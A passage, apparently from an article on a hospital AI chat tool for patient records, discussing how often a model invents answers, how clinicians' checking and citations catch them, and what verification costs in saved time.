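How many invented answers affect a patient depends partly on how many the clinician catches. Of the five invented answers in 1,000 questions, one would get through if clinicians caught 80%, and four would if they caught 20%. Clinicians could catch fewer when invented answers are rare. If 5% of questions were unanswerable, and a model invented answers to 10% of those and answered all the other questions, only about one in every 190 of its specific answers would be invented. A clinician who had checked 100 of them and found nothing invented might reasonably stop checking.

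Stanford's training video tells users they must verify replies before relying on them, but Shah and colleagues warn that people may check less as they get used to the tool. When they wrote, automatic citations linking each fact to its place in the record were still planned. Citations should make supported answers quicker to confirm, but GPT-5.4 sometimes chose the wrong source in EHRNote-ChatQA, so some links would probably need checking too.

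Checking also reduces the time the tool saves. The paper's estimate of $2.2 million a year for the chat window assumes that each query saves ten minutes of searching the chart, but confirming an abstention would require much of that searching. Shah and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor how often users open the source documents, which would at least show how often clinicians try to check.
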